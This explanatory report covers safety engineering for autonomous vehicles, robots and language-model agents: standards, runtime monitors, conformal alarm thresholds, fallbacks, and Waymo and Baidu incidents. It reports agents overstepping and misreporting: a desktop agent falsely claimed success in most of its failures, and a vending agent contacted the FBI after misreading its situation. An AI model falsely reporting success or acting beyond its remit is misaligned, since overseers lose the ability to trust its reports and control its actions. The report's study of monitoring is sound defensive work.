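ISO 21448, a voluntary standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Hazards under ISO 21448 arise because the specification is incomplete or because a working sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the conditions. Developers who follow the standard have to identify these weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun shining into a camera. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse.

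The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, and continue to monitor the car after release. A police traffic break would start out as hazardous and unknown for a company that had never considered one. Searching can reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, but nobody can count those that remain.

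UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists many topics the argument must address but doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark. The developer must also arrange an independent assessment and choose indicators that would show, once the product is in service, if a claim in the argument is false. These indicators resemble Leveson's assumption-based indicators.

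An assessor can still miss the same assumptions the developer missed. Shell Moerdijk's risk analyses satisfied Dutch legal requirements, and government inspectors mostly checked that the right procedures existed on paper.

### Applying the steps to language-model agents

Leveson expects AI in process control to make existing problems worse, including operators' difficulty in supervising automation. Designers can also apply the four steps to an agent that uses software tools. In the simulated home described earlier, an agent can schedule the kitchen lights to go off but receives no message if the command later fails. A control structure would show a command arrow with no feedback arrow, and the designers could add the missing message before any agent used the system.

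Two of the steps are harder with a language-model agent. An analyst can list every command a thermostat can give, but an agent with access to a command line can combine commands in ways that nobody listed. An analyst can also read a thermostat's process model from its variables, whereas a language model's view of the situation may change with the wording of its history. Placing requirements on the tools is therefore safer. For example, a booking system can reject a reservation if the room's record has changed since the agent last read it, regardless of the agent's view of the situation.

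## Detecting a mismatch during operation

Engineers can't list every assumption in advance, so an agent also needs a monitor, a program that raises an alarm during operation when something seems wrong. In the case of the waxed floor, the monitor might detect that the floor looks shinier than any in the robot's training images, that the robot stopped later than its model predicted, or that the robot keeps overshooting shelves, so that each carton takes twice as long as usual.

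A monitor that catches one of these signs can miss the others. If workers hang up a new banner, the images become unfamiliar but the robot's actions are still right. Clear wax may hardly change the images, even when it makes the robot's actions wrong. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) makes the same point about robot arms, which often cope with unfamiliar scenes and sometimes fail in scenes with no visible anomaly.

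### Unfamiliar inputs

A common method measures how far a new input lies from the training examples. Suppose the monitor reduces each image to the brightness of the floor, *x*, and the brightness of the shelves, *y*, both in standard deviations from their averages. The same lamps light both, so the two numbers have a correlation ρ of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance takes this correlation into account:

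distance = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

If someone turns up the lights and the floor and shelves both become 2 standard deviations brighter than usual, the distance is 2.1. If the floor is 2 standard deviations brighter than usual but the shelves are 2 darker, the distance is 8.9. The second distance is larger because the training images rarely combine a bright floor with dim shelves, even though neither value is remarkable alone.

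Real monitors usually work on the many values that a robot's neural network computes from its inputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned measure instead of a distance. One network has fixed random weights, and another is trained to reproduce its output on inputs from successful runs. The two outputs differ more when an input is unlike those in the successful runs.

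### Wrong predictions

An innovation, the difference between a sensor reading and its prediction, measures prediction error directly. A limit on single innovations will miss a small error that persists, so engineers often use a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. Let *z* be the innovation divided by its expected standard deviation:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary noise from building up in *W*, and engineers often set it to half the smallest shift they want to detect. In this run, *z* measures how far the robot stops beyond its predicted stopping point, *k* is 0.5, and *h* is 5.

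| Stop | Floor | z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Dry | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | Dry | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Waxed | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Waxed | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Waxed | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | Waxed | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Waxed | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | Waxed | 1.7 | 6.1 |

The alarm comes at the ninth stop, although no single value exceeds the usual limit of three standard deviations.

If the innovations are independent and normally distributed, this test gives a false alarm about once in 940 readings. Raising *h* to 10 cuts that to about once in 141,000. The average delay in detecting a shift of 1.5 standard deviations grows only from about 6 readings to 11. A limit on single readings with that lower false-alarm rate would take about 440 readings to detect the same shift.

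### Tasks that are going badly

A failure predictor learns from past runs to recognize when a task is failing. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal features of robot models, recorded during successful and failed runs. One version adds up the network's scores over time, so the total rises when a run keeps resembling past failures.

For language-model agents, *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) uses simpler signs of poor progress, such as repeated actions, little new information and a high share of tool errors. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that when tools return unreliable information, even the first tool call helps predict later failure.

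Poor progress doesn't establish a mismatch, because a carton may also be late because of a weak battery or a queue at the lift. A failure predictor may also have learned only which tasks are hard. Researchers often evaluate predictors by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached 0.841 on software-repair tasks using only facts known before the agent started. That is within the range reported for monitors that watch the agent work. A better test would compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.

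### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these methods produces a score and needs a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past runs. Suppose the company has 99 successful runs that it did not use to build the monitor. It records the highest score in each run, sorts these from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the distribution of the scores.

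*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector with a single fixed threshold. *SAFE* lets the threshold vary over the run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the small correction for the new run's own rank, so it calls its false-alarm level approximate.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it while catching just 10 per cent of failures. The guarantee also depends on having enough runs. With ten, the next run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so no threshold set from them can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9 per cent. Römer and colleagues used ten runs for each of their two real-world tasks and averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10 per cent. Ten runs are enough to guarantee only the loosest of those targets.

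The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old runs and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. If the company replaces its lamps, every later run may score higher, and the monitor might flag 40 per cent of successful runs. A different change might lower the scores and hide failures. The guarantee therefore fails when conditions change, which is also when a mismatch is most likely.

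However, a broken guarantee can be useful evidence. If the false-alarm rate were still 10 per cent, only about one in 2,400 sets of 20 successful runs would have 8 or more alarms.

### Variants for changing conditions

One variant gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current conditions. If rain fell during 10 per cent of the calibration runs but now falls during half of runs, each rainy calibration run gets a weight of 5 and each dry one 0.56. The company has to know these proportions, and weighting can't help with snow if none of the calibration runs had any.

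Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the threshold after each successful run. Let α be the target false-alarm rate, *a* the rate used to set the current threshold, and *err* 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

With a target false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a step size γ of 0.02, a false alarm lowers *a* from 0.10 to 0.082, which raises the threshold. Each run without an alarm raises *a* by 0.002. The long-run false-alarm rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing, but there may be many false alarms just after a change. The method also requires knowing which alarms were false, and if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

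Engineers can also create some of the changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter and reworded instructions to its training and calibration runs, and detection improved on all four setups. On one real robot, the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that flagging every run as a failure would have scored.

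Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set targets for both false alarms and early detection. Their procedure accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs give strong statistical evidence that it meets both targets, and otherwise returns none. They repeated the experiment 14 times with different training and test tasks. Depending on the target, 4 to 7 repetitions produced no threshold. When the procedure did return a threshold, it met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks in 40 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with at most 21 per cent for a standard conformal threshold. The comparison probably favours their method, because it leaves out the repetitions that produced no threshold.

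### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 step in 10,000 has a mismatch, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of them while giving a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other steps. In a million steps there are 100 mismatches, and the monitor catches 99. It also gives 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

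share of alarms that are real = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Here π is the share of cases with a problem, TPR is the share of those cases that the monitor flags, and FPR is the share of problem-free cases that it flags. When problems are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising the detection rate does. In the example, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real even if the monitor caught every mismatch. Cutting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 would raise that share to about 50 per cent.

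The same formula explains why laboratory results can look better than results in service. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on an agent that operates a desktop computer. The monitor flagged 42 per cent of failed tasks and 6.6 per cent of successful ones. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, so about 61 per cent of the alarms were real. If it had failed only 1 task in 100, 6 per cent of the alarms would have been real.

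### Combining evidence over time

Requiring several alarms in a row can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example with 1 mismatch in 10,000, if a mismatch lasts for several steps and errors at different steps are independent, about 49 per cent of double alarms and 99 per cent of triple alarms are real.

These figures hold only if false alarms are independent. Suppose a tenth of them come from a reflection that lasts for several steps. False triple alarms then happen about once in 1,000 steps instead of once in a million, and only about 9 per cent of triple alarms are real. Waiting for a third alarm also leaves less time to respond, and is too late for any mismatch that does its damage in the first step.

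Römer and colleagues compared alarms based on scores from different numbers of steps. Using a single step's score flagged most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run could be more accurate but gave much later alarms, mainly because failed runs last longer and so collect higher totals. Adding up scores from only recent steps gave the best compromise between accuracy and early alarms.

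### Detection rates and warning time

Römer and colleagues tested their monitor on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. It raised an alarm only when the inputs were unfamiliar and the robot's neural network also produced widely scattered actions for the same input. The desktop monitor by Kumar and colleagues fed six signals into a CUSUM, including unusual screens, the amount of text the agent wrote and phrases such as "not working". These signals indicate trouble in general, but they don't measure innovations, the differences between what a model of the computer predicts and what is observed.

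| Monitor and threshold | Failures caught (%) | Successes flagged (%) | When the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, most sensitive | 91 | 35 | 30% of the maximum run length |
| Römer and colleagues, conformal band | 72 | 16 | 47% of the maximum run length |
| CURA, 5% false-alarm target | 28 | 2.4 | 42 steps before the end |
| CURA, 10% target | 42 | 6.6 | 31 steps before the end |
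| CURA, 20% target | 61 | 16 | 19 steps before the end |

The times are averages for the robots and medians for the desktop agent, and cover only the failures the monitor caught. The 91 per cent result for robots comes from a threshold without a conformal guarantee. In the desktop tests, a looser threshold caught more failures but shortened the median warning time, probably because the extra failures took longer to show. On runs that Kumar and colleagues had not used for fitting or calibration, the 10 per cent setting did almost as well, catching 41 per cent of failures and flagging 5.6 per cent of successes.

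The desktop agent reported success in 64 of its 71 failures, so its reports were a poor substitute for a monitor. But the monitor caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with a wrong result.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of a simulated robot's camera image and trained a monitor to recognise the steps just before a failure. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.972 but gave 3.32 warnings per run when nothing blocked the image. Some of those warnings may have been correct, since the robot failed 43 of its 100 runs with a clear image.

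### Changes unlike those used for tuning

Most of these studies tested at least some conditions that were new to the monitor. *SAFE* withheld some tasks from training. Its monitor's average AUROC fell only from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.78 on the withheld ones, while that of a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 to 0.67. The withheld tasks used the same robots and simulators, so the change in conditions was fairly mild.

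Podolinsky and colleagues made a larger change by withholding whole skills, such as pushing a button. They measured the share of failures caught before they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40 per cent. Their monitor's score fell from 67.8 to 39.0 on withheld skills, and the Mahalanobis monitor's fell from 71.2 to 15.9. The Mahalanobis monitor therefore did worse than random alarms at the start of each run, which would score 20. An AI model labelled when each failure began, which makes the exact scores less certain.

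Changes to the camera or the agent also make monitors less accurate. Mahato and Ren's monitor scored 0.972 when they covered part of the image but 0.689 when they shifted it, with the same tasks and starting positions. When Kumar and colleagues gave the desktop agent a stronger planning model, the monitor's false-alarm rate tripled. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore recalibrate the monitor.

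Römer and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on ordinary successful runs, then tested with blocks of different sizes and a rope turned so that it bent differently. The rope test is useful because most of the other tests changed the task or the image, not the physics. However, the researchers chose the time window's length and the threshold type based on results in the test environments, so performance may be lower in new ones.

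### Mismatches that leave no trace

Some mismatches leave every available observation as the agent predicted. Suppose the warehouse robot measures distance by counting wheel turns, and its wheels have worn down by 1 per cent. When it has counted 200 metres, it has travelled only 198. The wheel counter's reading still matches the prediction, because both use the old wheel size. The reading is equally likely whether or not the wheels are worn, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that they are, and a better statistical test of the same readings can't detect the wear.

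A slow sensor error can also go undetected because the filter's estimate follows it. If a sensor drifts by 10 cm per reading and the filter's gain is 0.8, the innovation settles at only 12.5 cm. If the innovation's normal spread is 22 metres, as in the lander example, a CUSUM would not detect this shift, yet the estimate would be about 100 metres wrong after 1,000 readings.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar case in a document-editing task. The agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, although nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

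The robot needs an observation that the competing explanations predict differently. A camera that reads a floor marker every 20 metres would keep the error from worn wheels to about 20 cm. A second wheel counter would not help, since all the wheels wear at about the same rate. The company has to install and maintain the markers, and the new sensor will add false alarms. If two independent monitors each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and the robot stops for either, the combined rate is nearly 2 per cent.

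For software agents, an independent check can take fairly little work. Before the desktop agent changed anything, it inspected files and windows to check whether the task was possible. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the others. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task, and recommends comparing the agent's record with the actual state of the environment when the stakes are high.

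A robot can also take a deliberate test action. A dry floor and a waxed one may produce the same readings at a steady speed but different readings when the robot brakes hard. A gentle stop would look normal on either floor. The robot needs enough clear floor ahead in case it slides. If it runs a three-second test in each of 400 aisles a day, the tests take 20 minutes of its working day.

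## What the agent can do once its model is in doubt

Suppose a monitor warns that the warehouse floor may be slippery. The alarm could be false, but the robot must respond before anyone knows whether it is. It can gather more information, switch to a simpler controller, stop or ask a person. Each response depends on conditions that may also no longer hold because of a mismatch.

| Response | What it needs in order to work | How it could fail in the warehouse |
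|---|---|---|
| Gather more information | Time, and an observation that would differ if the model were wrong | The robot is already too close to a shelf to test its brakes |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A controller that doesn't rely on the doubtful part of the model, and a switch that acts early enough | The simpler controller also assumes a dry floor |
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | The robot blocks a fire exit |
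| Ask a person | Someone who answers in time and knows more than the agent, and a safe way to wait | Fifty robots ask at once |

### An advanced controller with a simple backup

Engineers may want to use a neural network that drives well but is too complicated to verify. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an arrangement for such cases called Simplex. It pairs the advanced controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch selects which one is in control. Runtime assurance is the general practice of checking a system's actions as it runs and overriding unsafe ones.

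In the warehouse, the advanced controller might steer around people and pallets, while the simple one only brakes in a straight line. Ten times a second, the robot goes through these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a speed and direction.
2. The switch predicts where the robot could be a tenth of a second later if it followed the proposal.
3. The switch checks whether the simple controller could still stop the robot safely from all of those positions.
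4. If it could, the proposal goes to the wheels. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.
5. The advanced controller gets control back only when the robot is well clear of danger, so that control doesn't flick back and forth.

The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. On a dry floor, the robot needs about 1.4 metres to stop from its usual speed of 1.5 metres per second. It can travel another 15 centimetres before the next check, so the simple controller has to take over about 1.6 metres from an obstacle.

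### The switch has an internal model too

If the floor is waxed and the robot can brake only half as hard, the switch still hands over to the simple controller at 1.6 metres, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1 metre per second. Both worked as verified, but the verification assumed a dry floor.

If engineers set the switch for a waxed floor, it would hand over at 2.7 metres. But on a dry floor, the robot would brake for many obstacles that the advanced controller could have steered around. The switch also needs to detect the obstacle. A separate laser scanner would protect the switch against faults in the main camera, but not against a wrong braking rate.

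A simple backup can also be less accurate than the system it replaces. When Hakuto-R's software stopped using the altimeter, it fell back on an altitude estimate based on the mission plan, and that estimate was off by about 5 km.

### Operating limits

Operating limits are meant to keep an agent out of conditions its model doesn't cover. A company could restrict its robot to dry floors and marked aisles, and engineers would then need to test it only there. Regulators can also impose limits. California's rules for automated vehicles let its Department of Motor Vehicles restrict an operator's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The freeway ban after the construction-zone incidents was a limit of this kind.

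Limits on where and when a car may drive are easy to enforce, because the car can compare its position with a map and the operator can check the time. A rule against flooded roads is much harder to enforce, because the car has to recognise the water and judge its depth, and its model may be wrong about both. Conditions can also change during a trip, so if trips last up to 30 minutes, the operator has to stop accepting the longest ones 30 minutes before a storm arrives.

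Waymo tracked a storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). The company paused service at about 11 am. Reducing the fleet leaves fewer cars to get stuck, but doesn't make the remaining cars better at recognising deep water.

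A limit on operation can also replace recognition. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo not to operate during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. He asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating once its cars have repeatedly broken a traffic rule. Waymo would have lost some rides by limiting its hours, but the limit would have kept its cars away from most stopped school buses, whether or not they recognised them.

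### Reversible and limited actions

An agent that doubts its model can choose actions it can undo. A software agent can archive files instead of deleting them, or book a hotel room with free cancellation. But the agent's belief that an action is reversible is also part of its model, and may be wrong. If free cancellation ends at noon but the agent has recorded the deadline as midnight, it could cancel in the afternoon and be charged.

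Limits on force, speed or spending can hold even when the agent's model is wrong, provided that something outside the agent enforces them. Halving a robot's speed cuts its energy in a collision to a quarter. To get a stopped car off a fast road, a remote Waymo employee can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles. Waymo described this tool in a February letter published by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), and said nobody had used it outside training.

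A limit on each action doesn't limit the total loss. An agent that can spend up to £50 per order can still lose £5,000 by placing 100 unnecessary orders. A daily limit of £200 per agent would prevent that, but 1,000 copies making the same mistake could still lose £200,000 in a day, so the company running them also needs a limit for all the copies together. Limits can also be too tight. A gripper that can't press harder than 15 newtons will never crush a thin plastic bottle, but it will drop the heaviest wet one.

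### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune reports, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some of them blocked streets while they waited. Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a fuller account in January. The city replied in February with records from its emergency services, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give this sequence:

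| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters at the substation have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
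| 5.43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

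The city identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

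### How the queue grows

Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. During a power cut they receive 60. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so 600 requests are waiting after 30 minutes, and the newest will wait 15 minutes for an answer. If demand then returns to 20 a minute, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

These figures are illustrative, because Waymo's letter to the senator gave no request rates. Each waiting request leaves a car waiting, so a backlog of 600 would stop nearly three quarters of the 829 cars. In practice, blocked cars would hold up others and might prompt more requests. The delay in clearing the backlog may partly explain why the city received so many reports after Waymo had suspended service.

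Acting early greatly reduces the total wait. Suppose an alert after five minutes prompts the company to notify every car of the power cut, and this reduces requests to 20 a minute. At that point 100 requests are waiting, and the staff clear them in another five minutes. The cars wait about 500 minutes in total, compared with 18,000 if the company notifies them after half an hour.

Waymo has since made both kinds of change. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and make fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo announced better staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

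The order in which staff answer requests also affects how long cars wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspects that robotaxi companies sort and assign requests poorly, which can make delays much worse than a shortage of staff alone would. He noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. In the example above, a car in front of an ambulance would wait 15 minutes if staff answered requests in the order they arrived, but only moments if they answered urgent ones first.

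### A cause that affects every car

Suppose a company has 800 cars, each of which needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at once. The chance that more than 20 need help at the same moment is less than 1 in 10,000, so 20 remote staff would almost always be enough. But if a power cut makes one car in ten need help at the same time, the company would need 80 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

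Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Sharing staff between cities helps during a local power cut, because cars elsewhere, such as in Phoenix, carry on as usual, but it helps less with a fault in software that every car uses.

In San Francisco, the cars apparently recognised most dark signals and had a suitable response. The more serious mismatch was in Waymo's planning, which had not allowed for so many confirmation requests at once. Waymo says it introduced these requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Koopman told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

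The event that puts the agent's model in doubt can also disable its fallback. The power cut affected Waymo's own facilities, and experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their phone connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports a loss of connection, but Waymo blames the number of requests. Waymo's letter to the senator says a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A car that is still connected but waiting in a long queue might not trigger that rule, but a time limit on waiting would cover both cases.

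### Where stopping is safe

Stopping, which engineers often treat as the safe choice, usually is safe for a robot in an empty aisle. But a descending lander can't stop, and whether a car can stop safely depends on where it is. When a car can't complete its trip, it should reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard, which a car would not meet if it simply paused in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't.

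On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no injuries. Cars also stalled on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for automated vehicles.

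A stop that is safe at first may not stay safe. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in holiday gridlock in July 2026 until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. A car that waits for help therefore needs to keep enough charge to leave.

### Preparing for a larger emergency

Koopman's main concern is an earthquake, which could damage the phone network and leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations.

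San Francisco asked the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans with local agencies. Waymo told regulators that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for their current rulemaking. Waymo had already made changes, and a slow answer on one unusual evening is weak evidence about its service in general. But the city's request concerns larger fleets and worse emergencies, and Waymo's changes mostly address dark traffic lights. An alert about dark signals, for example, wouldn't help much if collapsed buildings blocked the streets.

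California has since adopted some requirements that apply in any emergency. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order vehicles to leave an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). But San Francisco's fire department said at the March hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even after firefighters reach them by phone.

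### Whether agents ask at the right time

An agent deciding whether to ask a person for help has to weigh that person's time against the mistakes it could avoid. Suppose a robot's wrong grasp costs £20 and a question takes £1 of a worker's time. If the worker is always right, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5 per cent. If the worker gives a wrong answer one time in ten, asking still leaves an expected loss of £2 from wrong grasps, so the threshold rises to 15 per cent. It rises further if waiting for an answer also costs money.

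Waymo's cars seem to request help more often than they need to. In its letter to the senator, Waymo explains that a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. These extra requests cause little delay on an ordinary day, because an answer takes seconds on average, but during the power cut they helped create the backlog.

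An agent can ask for help at the right time and still get a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car asked a remote employee whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

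Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice. In a video it cites, a car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. This protection works when the car has good evidence of its own, but it is weaker when the advice concerns what the car is unsure about, as in Austin. Senator Edward Markey's office concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on the industry's claim that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

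The experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence about whether language-model agents ask for help at the right time, because neither scored agents on this. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested usually reported success when it had failed, and an agent that thinks it has finished has little reason to ask for help. The desktop agent was better at recognising impossible tasks before it started. The vending agent that contacted the FBI looked for outside help, but only after it had misunderstood its situation.

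Conformal prediction, which sets alarm thresholds from past runs, can also help an agent decide when to ask a person for help. The agent scores its possible actions and keeps every one above a threshold, which is chosen so that the right action is among those kept at least 90 per cent of the time. If one action remains, the agent takes it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. In unfamiliar conditions, where that rate no longer holds, the agent may keep a single wrong action and never ask, or every agent in a fleet may keep two actions and ask at the same moment.
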